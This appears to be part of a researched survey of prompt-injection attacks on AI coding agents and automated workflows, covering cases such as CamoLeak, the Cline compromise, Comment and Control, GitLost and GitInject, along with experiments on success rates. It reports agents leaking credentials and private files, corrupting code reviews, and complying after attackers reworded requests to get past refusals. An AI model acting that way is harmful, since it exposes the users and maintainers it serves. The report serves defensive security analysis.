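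In his demonstrations, Mayraz obtained the description of an unfixed security hole from an issue in a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for access keys to Amazon's cloud service and send him the result.

GitHub told Mayraz on 14 August that it had fixed the problem. Legit Security says that GitHub switched off all images in Copilot Chat, while SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* says that it disallowed the use of Camo to leak user information, which could be a narrower change. Neither source mentions a change to links, although Mayraz first got the data out through a link.

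### What a vendor can patch

| | GitHub MCP server | GitLab Duo | Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the text | Someone who opened an issue on a public repository | Someone who proposed code to a public project | Someone who opened a pull request |
| Whose permissions the assistant used | The account owner's, through an access token or sign-in | Those of the user asking Duo | Those of the user asking Copilot |
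| How the data left | A public pull request that the agent wrote | An image request from the user's browser | First a link that the user clicked, then image requests through GitHub's proxy |
| What the vendor changed | Blocks secrets, removes hidden text, and offers a filter for strangers' text | No longer shows images or forms from outside domains | No longer shows images, according to Legit Security |
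| Whether the change closed the route | No, unless the user turns on the filter and it covers the tools in use | Yes, for outside images | Yes, for images |

A vendor can patch a leak without losing much functionality when the data leaves through a feature that the assistant hardly needs. GitLab and GitHub could remove images from their assistants' answers because a developer who asks for an explanation of some code rarely needs a picture from another website. GitHub could not remove pull requests from its MCP server so easily, because opening them is one of the main reasons to connect an agent. When the data leaves through the agent's normal work in this way, the remaining options are to limit what the agent reads or to check each write against what it has already read.

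GitHub's bug bounty rules make a similar distinction. GitHub does not pay for reports showing only that planted text can influence Copilot, but it may pay if the text moves data from one repository to another. CamoLeak did that, so it would probably still qualify. The terms for the MCP server are narrower. GitHub says the server "can reach whatever you can reach", and a report must show the server returning data or taking an action that the user's token should not allow. Invariant Labs' demonstration would not qualify, because the token covered the private repositories. Under these terms, a developer who connects an agent with a broad token is responsible for how the agent uses it.

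Google took a comparable position on Antigravity, its code editor with a built-in agent. Willison (2025) reported in November that Google listed data theft through prompt injection of the editor's browser agent among its "known issues". Google was working on fixes but would not pay for further reports of the problem.

### Success rates and real use

A single working demonstration shows that a particular version of a product let an agent read private data and output it publicly, with nothing in between to stop it. That is enough for a vendor to justify a fix. To judge how likely a leak is, a developer would also need to know how often the attack succeeds, and neither Invariant Labs nor Legit Security says how many attempts failed.

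Some attempts are likely to fail, because a language model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes another attack from mid-2025, in which Copilot Chat followed instructions that a tester had put in the name of a file. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4, but was "not successful on every attempt". According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found the same model the most resistant of those he tested on Copilot in VS Code, though he could still trick it reliably. He showed that a malicious issue or pull request could make the agent leak the developer's GitHub token without asking for confirmation, a flaw that has since been fixed. The two tests used different attacks, so their results need not conflict, and neither gives a success rate for the models that developers use now.

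The researchers also arranged favourable conditions. They knew that the victim's account held something worth taking, and they played the victim and asked the harmless question themselves. A real attacker has to wait until someone with valuable access asks an assistant about the page that contains the planted text. However, opening an issue takes almost no effort, and an attacker could plant the same text in thousands of projects, so even a low success rate might yield some private code.

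Neither company reports a real victim. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) reproduces an assessment of the Duo flaw that GitLab fixed in November 2025. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made the assessment a few days after the fix and listed exploitation as "none". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies CamoLeak as an "AI Incident due to realized harm", but Legit Security describes only leaks that Mayraz produced in his own tests. A count of incidents from such a database would therefore include demonstrations.

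The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody used these methods. The user sees no sign of a leak through a transparent image, and the attacker has no reason to announce it. A leak through a public pull request is easier to investigate because the pull request stays on the platform, where researchers can search for it.

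## Demonstrations and incidents with agents that run automatically

The attacks shown by Invariant Labs and Legit Security depended on a developer asking an assistant about the planted text. In an automated workflow, the attacker's own issue or pull request can start the agent, with no developer present to refuse a tool call or notice an odd answer. The agent also runs inside a job that may hold credentials for building and publishing the software, and most of the attacks below targeted those credentials.

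### What a stranger's issue can start

A job runs on a computer called a runner, usually a virtual machine that GitHub creates for that job and then discards. Depending on the workflow, the runner may receive the repository's files, the text of issues and pull requests, the workflow token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and keys for other companies' services (Microsoft, 2026). An ordinary job uses these in steps that somebody wrote in advance, whereas an agent decides on its steps after reading the issue.

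Even a project that publishes nothing usually has one secret worth stealing, the key its agent needs to use the model. Attackers can also plan ahead. Microsoft points out that a public repository's workflow files are public too, and these show which event starts the agent, which tools it has and where its output goes.

Some of these workflows don't respond to strangers. Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running Claude Code in a job, normally starts only for people with write access. A maintainer who wants it to sort bug reports from the public has to remove that restriction.

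In other cases, a maintainer starts the agent without knowing what it will read. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot agent that began with a plausible feature request containing malicious instructions the maintainer could not see. The maintainer only had to assign the request to Copilot, which then introduced a weakness into the project's automated workflows. The attacker could trigger this weakness from their own account to steal the repository's secrets.

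### PromptPwnd and the Cline compromise

In December 2025, the security company Aikido Security gave the name PromptPwnd to a general pattern in which a workflow copies text from an issue, pull request or commit into the prompt of a model that has tools to run commands or change the repository with the job's credentials. Aikido found the pattern in workflows built on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's AI Inference and Google's Gemini CLI, and said at least five Fortune 500 companies had such workflows. In Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, an agent sorted new issues, and an instruction planted in an issue could make it write the job's credentials into that issue. Google fixed this within four days of Aikido's report.

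Some of the workflows that Aikido found would start only for people with write access, so a stranger could not have attacked every company with the pattern.

Two months later, an attack of this type did real damage. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in a code editor or as a command-line program from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. In December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues and that anyone with a GitHub account could start. Adnan Khan, who had also found the Copilot weakness, discovered that an issue's title could make Claude run commands.

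The sorting job did not have Cline's publishing tokens, which belonged to a separate job that released a new version every night. But the two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps between jobs to save time. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could put altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to load them, and obtain the tokens. A maintainer who checked only which secrets the sorting job received would have thought it safe. GitHub now warns developers who write agentic workflows not to share a writable cache between runs that handle outsiders' contributions and runs on protected branches.

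Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after getting no useful reply. Cline removed the workflow that day and began replacing its tokens, but it revoked the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. According to Cline's post-mortem, someone used that token on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the developer's computer. People downloaded the release roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so that it was available.

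OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the intruder didn't expose a private repository because Cline's code was already public. But with the same token, they could have published a program that searched developers' machines for access tokens. Cline has since replaced the long-lived publishing token with short-lived credentials issued for each release.

### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong tested agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and published the results in April 2026 as "Comment and Control". The name plays on "command and control", the usual term for a server attackers use to control computers they have broken into. According to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, this attack needs no such server. The attacker sends the instructions through GitHub and reads the secrets there in a comment or commit.

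| Agent | Where the planted text was | What leaked | How it came back | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | The key for Anthropic's service and the workflow token | A comment on the pull request | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Comments on an issue | The key for Google's model | A comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| Copilot agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | GitHub tokens from the agent's environment | A commit in a pull request | $500 |

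The agents from Anthropic and Google could start as soon as the attacker posted. Copilot started only after someone assigned it the issue, as in Khan's attack.

Returning the secrets through GitHub bypasses the common precaution of blocking a job from contacting unfamiliar servers. An administrator who does this must still let the job contact GitHub so the agent can post its review. GitHub ran Copilot behind such a firewall, scanned for secrets, and filtered the agent's environment, but the researchers got past all three protections.

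The vendors paid for the reports but did not publish security advisories. VPNCentral, citing VentureBeat, reported that no CVE covered the attack. A CVE is a numbered entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, and many companies rely on automatic tools to check their software against it. Those tools cannot warn a project about a flaw that has no entry, even if the project still runs an old version of the affected component.

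The bounties are a poor measure of severity. Anthropic paid the smallest one, although it rated the flaw in its tool critical, at 9.4 out of 10. It warns in the tool's instructions that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests, so the maintainer has to decide which pull requests to trust before the agent reviews them.

### A gap in Claude Code's sandbox

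Anthropic's Claude Code Action guards against credential theft when a workflow lets people without write access start the agent. It runs the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with the secrets removed. Microsoft found that the tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox, in the main Claude Code process, which still had the key for Anthropic's service. Linux presents a process's settings as a file, so the agent could get the key by reading that file.

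Microsoft's researchers also had to overcome two other defences to extract the key. Claude is likely to refuse to print a credential, and GitHub hides text that looks like a known type of key. The researchers overcame both by giving the request a harmless-sounding purpose and having the agent alter the key before printing it. An attacker could then have collected the key from an issue comment, a web request or, in some configurations, the job's public log.

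The researchers first had an AI model probe the component for an hour without its source code, which produced nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the code and directing its search themselves.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, by blocking the reading tool from some sensitive system files. Microsoft's account gives no CVE number. The key is still in the process that reads the stranger's text, so the fix depends on Anthropic having found every other way to read the key.

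Google fixed a different kind of flaw in Gemini CLI that April, and this time it published an advisory, with the maximum severity score of 10. When Gemini CLI ran in a job with no user present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. A stranger could add settings to that folder through a pull request and make the runner execute commands, without needing prompt injection. Google changed the program so that someone has to mark the folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads its settings.

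### From a stolen credential to private code

None of these attacks copied a private repository directly. How close each one came depends on the credential.

Suppose Ana has an agent that answers new issues on her public weather library, and an attacker obtains everything in the agent's job. The workflow token gives access only to the weather library, which anyone can already read, and it expires when the job ends. If the job had write access, the attacker could change the library's code before then. The model API key doesn't give access to any repositories, but the attacker can use it to run up Ana's bill, though model providers tend to detect and block leaked keys quickly.

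If Ana has also stored her classic personal token in the job, perhaps so the agent can consult the billing code, the attacker can download all her repositories with their full history, even after the job has ended, and restricting the agent's tools no longer helps.

The attacker can go further with a token that can change a repository's workflows. GitHub does not show the value of a stored secret to anyone, including the owner, but it does give secrets to workflow jobs, so an attacker can add a job that sends them out. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) reports a campaign in which attackers use stolen GitHub tokens to take secrets from private repositories. GitHub holds workflows that look malicious until somebody approves them, but this protection does not apply in private repositories. The attack works with any suitable token, whether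 it came from an agent or from somewhere else.

An attacker with a publishing token can reach private code indirectly. The token lets the attacker put a program on the computers of developers who trust the package, and many of those computers hold GitHub tokens.

### GitLost

In GitLost, the agent itself published the private file, so the attacker never needed a token. Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Security described the attack on 6 July 2026. The target was a workflow in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that GitHub recommends over running an ordinary coding agent in a job. Levi, in *GitLost*, says that the workflow had four relevant properties:

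- it started when an issue was assigned to someone;
- it read the issue's title and body;
- it could reply with a public comment;
- it could read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository called poc. The issue looked like a note from a sales executive who had just met a customer, and consisted of a short list of requests. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, one request concerned the colour of a login page, another asked about the public repository's README, and a third asked about the README in a private repository called testlocal.

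Once the issue had been assigned, the agent started, fetched both READMEs and posted their contents in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the researchers also asked for the README of a third, public repository, which didn't have one. The private README contained only the repository's name and a few words of description. The comment could have held a longer or more sensitive file, but Noma did not show whether the agent would have published something like a customer list as readily.

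Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. Someone without a role in a project normally cannot assign its issues, so the attacker would have been waiting for a maintainer or an automated rule to assign it. Levi says an automation assigned the issue in the test, but MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. The difference matters little for organizations that assign every new issue automatically, and Levi reports that the attack also worked with triggering events other than assignment.

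GitHub had a safeguard against such requests, and it worked at first. Levi tried several variations until a small change of wording made the model comply. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) explains that the model interpreted the reworded request as part of the task it was already doing. Levi does not say how many attempts this took.

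The accounts disagree about which safeguard failed. Agentic Workflows can run a separate check on the agent's proposed output before publishing it, and MCP Directory assumes that the new wording got past this check. Levi and Expert Insights describe a model that stopped refusing, which sounds more like a failure of the agent's own training. If they are right, the separate check either was not running or did not flag a comment that quoted a README. The comment contained no password or hostile code, so there was little in it to flag.

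Sources also disagree about the model. Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot, but the workflow file that Noma published specifies Claude Opus 4.6. The file is better evidence because GitHub ran the workflow from it. Anthropic has since released newer models.

MCP Directory also examined the compiled version of the workflow. The agent read repositories through GitHub's own MCP server with a read-only token. A separate component posted the comment. It checked that the agent was allowed to comment, but not where the text came from. Each component worked as configured. The read-only token did not keep the file private, because the leak required only permission to read the file and permission to post a comment.

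### Whether GitLost is a vulnerability

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* follows Noma in calling GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights blames a misconfigured workflow. Which description is right depends largely on how the agent got access to the private repository.

By default, the agent could not have read other private repositories. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the workflow's author must first add a personal access token or a GitHub App. Several developers made this point on Noma's test issue. One of them, quoted by MCP Directory, asked how it could be GitHub's vulnerability if the researchers had created a token for private repositories and handed it to an AI. Another noted that GitHub tells authors in its documentation to give access to as few repositories as possible. On Hacker News,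 a commenter compared the setup to running ordinary jobs on strangers' pull requests with secrets available, a mistake that developers have long known to avoid.

These objections are factually correct. GitLost let strangers into private repositories only at organizations that used Agentic Workflows, had given an agent a broad token, and had let it answer the public. Like Invariant Labs' demonstration, it would not qualify under GitHub's bounty terms for the MCP server.

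MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organizations have set up the same conditions. It expects that some have, because one token for the whole organization is much more convenient than one per repository. That is plausible, but neither MCP Directory nor Noma counted such workflows.

GitHub's design also makes the mistake easier to commit and harder to notice. Authors can limit which repositories the agent may read, but if they omit the setting, the agent can read every repository the token covers. GitHub's instructions for creating the token offer a choice between specific repositories and "All repositories". An author who adds a token to reach one private repository may therefore give the agent access to many others.

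The author can also save the token under a reserved name, and Agentic Workflows will then use it even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. Noma probably did this, because its published file doesn't mention a token and requests permission only to read the repository it is in and to post a comment. A colleague who reviewed that file would have seen a cautious configuration and no sign that the agent could read private code in other repositories.

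Because of the default filter on outsiders' text, a stranger might not have been able to repeat the attack. MCP Directory says the filter was active in Noma's test, but Noma owned the repositories and may have posted the issue from an account that the filter lets through. If so, the test does not show that a stranger's issue would have reached the agent. However, a workflow meant to answer the public would need the filter turned off.

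The workflow author made the mistake of granting the access, while GitHub was responsible for the safeguard that failed. The access matters more because without it the reworded request would have produced an error. The term "critical vulnerability" is misleading insofar as it suggests a flaw that GitHub could fix for everyone with an update. Noma compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers could fix SQL injection, but InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a commenter who doubts that the same remedy can work for agents.

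Another Hacker News commenter, quoted by MCP Directory, proposed treating the agent as a different kind of web form. It would act for the person who wrote the issue and have only permissions that person has. An agent replying to a stranger could then read only public repositories, whatever the issue said. This is close to Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, in which users supply the authority for their own requests. The proposal would rule out some useful workflows, such as checking a public bug report against private design notes, unless someone inside the organization started the private part.

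### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about GitLost before publishing and, according to SiliconANGLE, published with GitHub's knowledge. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, Noma proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when the story came out in early July and did not reply to questions from The Register. MCP Directory found no CVE, code fix or public statement after the disclosure.

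GitHub had disclosed the underlying limit in its description of the filter for outsiders' text. A team that read this description would know about the risk of leaks between repositories, but would have to connect it with the separate page on tokens.

A few weeks before the disclosure, GitHub announced a change that may reduce the number of stored tokens. According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), organizations can now be billed directly for an agent's use of Copilot, without a personal access token. Workflows that read other private repositories still need a token or an app.

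*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October for every repository on github.com. *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (InfoQ, 2026) cautions that the product's protections do not cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs.

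## Controlled experiments on attacks and defences

The GitLost test shows that an agent can publish a private file, but not how often it would do so or which workflow change would have prevented it. To find out, researchers repeat an attack while changing one thing at a time, such as the model or where they plant the text. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) used this method on real automated workflows on GitHub. Other researchers have tested coding editors and held a public competition, and AI companies publish their own measurements for new models.

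### Real workflows in temporary repositories

GitInject is a program that creates a new public repository for each run and installs a workflow in it, along with the source files and secrets the workflow needs. It plants the attack in an issue or pull request, waits for GitHub to run the job, records the outcome and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues owned all the repositories and paid for the models, so they put nobody else's project at risk.

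The researchers tested five workflows. Two use Anthropic's Claude Code Action, one to review pull requests and the other to sort issues. The others use OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cline. With one exception, the researchers kept the settings in the vendors' published examples. In September 2026, a search of GitHub returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention the Codex equivalent and 1,600 that mention Gemini's. Many of the Claude workflows probably keep the default setting, which lets only people with write access start them, so a stranger could attack only some of them.

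The experiment has eleven attack scenarios:

- five try to steal a credential;
- four try to make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw in the proposed code;
- one asks the agent to list the owner's private repositories;
- one tries to run up the owner's bill with a very long pull request that asks for a very long answer.

Not every scenario applies to every workflow, so Isbarov and colleagues tested 23 pairings of the two. The attack succeeded against at least one model in 15 of them. Credential theft succeeded in 5 of 10 pairings, and corrupted reviews in 5 of 6. They ran each attack five times with each model they tried it on, and on GitHub the five runs always had the same result.

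GitInject detects theft by checking through GitHub's own interface whether the secret has appeared in public, which planted text cannot influence. Corrupted reviews are harder to score because the attack succeeds when the agent fails to mention something. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged those reviews, and the researchers read every verdict they reported.

### Configuration-file injection

Coding agents look in a repository for a file of standing instructions. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. Maintainers use these files to explain, for example, how to run the tests or which code style to follow. The agent's software loads the file before the task begins and presents it to the model as guidance from the project. Anthropic's component tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

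In configuration-file injection, an attacker adds or changes one of the agent's configuration files in a pull request. Before the agent reviews the request, the job's checkout step copies the project to the runner as it would look after a merge. This puts the attacker's file where the agent's software expects the maintainers' own. Suppose Ana has an agent that reviews pull requests to her weather library, and a stranger proposes a small correction together with a new CLAUDE.md. The agent begins its review by loading the stranger's file as if Ana had written it, even though she hasn't read or merged anything.

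The Comment and Control attacks used ordinary text in issues and pull requests, which has less authority than CLAUDE.md. The model receives this text as material for the task, and models have become better at refusing instructions they find there. A model that refuses those instructions may still follow the same ones in CLAUDE.md, because the software has marked the file as trusted and the model has no way to verify who wrote it. Isbarov and colleagues point out that vendors cannot simply remove the file's authority, since maintainers need a way to give their agents instructions that the agents will follow.

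In one version of the attack, the researchers told the agent to find a credential on the runner and include it in its review comment. By default, the checkout step saves the workflow token on the runner's disk for later steps to use, and an agent with a shell can read it there. With Gemini, the researchers also obtained the key for Google's model. Gemini CLI removes that key from the environment of the commands it starts but keeps it in its main process, where a command could still read it. Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code. Telling the agent to fetch Google's key failed in every run when the instruction was in the pull request's description, and succeeded in every run when the instruction was in GEMINI.md.

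In the other version, which needed no credential or command, the pull request added a security check with a subtle flaw that would let an attacker work out a secret from small differences in response time. The planted file contained an instruction for the reviewing agent to leave that kind of code to another team. Claude pointed out the flaw when the file was absent but described the code as appropriate when it was present. A maintainer who relied on the second review might merge the flawed code.

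Some of these results depend on settings that a project may not use. GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from forks. To test the theft of a project's Gemini key, Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to a trigger that does supply secrets, which Google documents with a security warning. A project that kept Google's default trigger would not lose its key this way. The Claude and Codex agents also need model keys, so a stranger could probably attack those workflows only in projects that supply keys to jobs triggered by pull requests from forks.

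### Results by model and entry point

| Model | Attacks that worked through issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
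| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

These counts leave out the billing attack and the tests on Cline. Six of the nine models refused everything that arrived as issue or pull request text, but seven followed the instructions in both configuration files. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted both routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both configuration files, so a maintainer can't assume a newer model will solve the problem.

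Isbarov and colleagues also compared the two routes by giving the same model the same instruction in the same workflow, once in the pull request's description and once in a configuration file. They gave two instructions to each of the seven models that had followed a configuration file, for a total of fourteen comparisons. In ten, the instruction worked only from the configuration file. In the other four, it worked by both routes. GPT-4o mini followed both instructions by either route, and the two Flash models produced corrupted reviews by either route.

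Language models rarely behave as consistently as they did in these runs, so the researchers checked whether the results depended on exact wording. For each route, they had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, then tested them on Sonnet 4.5. All twenty paraphrases placed in configuration files worked, and all twenty placed in descriptions failed.

Five runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. If an attack has failed *n* times and never succeeded, the upper end of the 95% interval that the researchers use (the Wilson interval) for its true success rate is

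*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

An attack that failed in all five runs against Opus 4.7 may still have a true success rate as high as 43.4%. A researcher would need 73 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%. Conversely, an attack that worked in all five runs may have a true success rate as low as 56.6%. The researchers also reported the attacks to the vendors before publishing, so some may no longer work.

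To find out whether the problem is specific to GitHub, Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They wrote both workflows themselves around Claude Code and did not test GitLab's own assistant, Duo. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each platform when the instructions were in CLAUDE.md. When the instructions were in a pull request's description, both attacks always failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face they stole the token in all five runs and corrupted the review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a description the same authority as a configuration file, but they did not examine the agent.

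The scenario closest to a leak of private repositories involved Cline. Anyone who could comment on an issue could start the agent, and an issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request made it publicly list the owner's private repositories. Cline was using GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model. The same attack failed against the Claude and Gemini workflows. Since a workflow token covers only one repository, the agent presumably had a broader credential.

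None of GitInject's scenarios involved copying files from a second private repository, so it measures credential theft and corrupted reviews but not how often an agent would publish private code, as in GitLost. Most of the stolen credentials were workflow tokens, which a thief could not have used to download other private code.

### What simulated tests miss

Researchers usually test prompt injection in a simulator, which intercepts an agent's tool calls and returns invented results. This is quicker and cheaper than running real jobs. Isbarov and colleagues compared live runs with three simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, on 69 attack channels. A channel is a combination of an attack, a model and a task, such as having Sonnet 4.5 review a pull request that contains a particular planted instruction. In live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 69 channels.

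| Benchmark | Working channels it detected, of 14 | Failed channels it predicted would work, of 55 | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live runs more often than AgentDojo did, because they predicted failure every time and most channels did fail. They detected none of the attacks that worked.

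The simulators missed attacks that depended on something only a real runner has, such as the token that the checkout step saves. A model in a simulator may follow the planted instruction and look for the token, but the simulated shell returns nothing, so the benchmark records a failed attack. The simulators also don't load CLAUDE.md as trusted guidance. AgentDojo's false alarms occurred because a real runner hides some secrets from the agent's commands and blocks connections to outside servers, and AgentDojo does neither.

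GitHub's rules can also stop an attack that would otherwise work. With help from Sonnet 4.5, the researchers devised an attack on a workflow in which Claude repairs code after a failed test. The attacker's pull request puts instructions in the error log, and Claude then moves the label of a published release to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the job did not start because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for. They therefore dropped the scenario. In a simulator without that rule, the attack would have looked like a serious vulnerability.

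The miss rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Six of the ten tasks relied on things that exist only on a real runner, so the simulators were almost certain to do badly. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks were not designed for automated workflows, and that a simulator with a more realistic runner would miss less. AgentDojo can still test whether planted text changes an agent's tool calls, as researchers did for CaMeL and FIDES, but a good result does not mean the credentials in a particular workflow are safe.

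### Coding editors on a developer's computer

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a related attack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding editors with built-in agents. Developers often download files of coding rules for these editors from public collections. In this experiment, the developer chose to import a rules file in which an attacker had planted instructions, whereas GitInject's configuration files arrived in pull requests that nobody had accepted.

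Liu and colleagues' testing program, AIShellJack, contains 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The researchers took the commands from an existing library for testing security software and removed words such as "steal" from the descriptions so that the requests looked like ordinary technical work. They then put the instructions into rule files from a popular collection and had the editors work on matching open-source projects. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks made the editor run an unauthorized command, depending on the setup. The editors used Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models.

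These percentages cover commands that only collect information about the computer as well as commands that gather or send data, so they are not leak rates. In a separate demonstration, Liu and colleagues planted an instruction to send a project's API keys to a server they controlled, and Cursor tried to do so, saying it was for debugging.

Liu and colleagues also assumed that the developer lets the editor run commands without asking. They say this is common, and they needed it to automate the experiment. They add that asking does not always help, citing flaws in Claude Code and Copilot that let commands run before the program asked whether to trust a project.

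### A public competition

Liu's team and Isbarov's team mostly used fixed instructions, whereas a real attacker can adjust the text until it works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which participants could do this. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

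The competition had 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. Each one gave the attacker a fixed place to plant text, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request's description. An attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Concealment matters because many users read only that answer.

In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.51%, compared with 3.13% against agents that operate a computer's screen and 4.82% against agents that call other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

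A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. Although 99.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 failed, participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger who opens an issue usually knows less. But the rates are averages over every attempt, including those of beginners, so a skilled attacker might do better. A few participants influenced the results disproportionately. One found a template that worked, with only small changes, in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

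The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on a resistant model can therefore often be reused against agents built on less resistant ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Resistance depended more on which company had trained the model, and presumably on how it did so.

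Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company has also started a three-week bug bounty for injection attacks on agents set up as companies deploy them.

### Measurements for newer models

All the models above are at least several months old, and the AI companies' own tests suggest that newer ones resist injection better. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which cites Anthropic's report on Fable 5, released in June, injection attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, a version of the same model, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

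OpenAI reports separate figures for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's standing instructions, and for indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in August. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives October figures that imply GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, the kind that matters for an agent reading issues posted by strangers, have remained much harder to stop.

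Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests, so these numbers can't be used to compare the safety of their models. The numbers also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Fable 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers Astra.

At a rate of 0.41%, about four in 1,000 agents would still follow the planted text. Repeated attempts on one target raise the attacker's chances. VentureBeat reported that in one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, an older model, the success rate without extra safeguards rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Some targets evidently resist repeated attempts while others fail quickly. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, and the final rate would be close to 100%.

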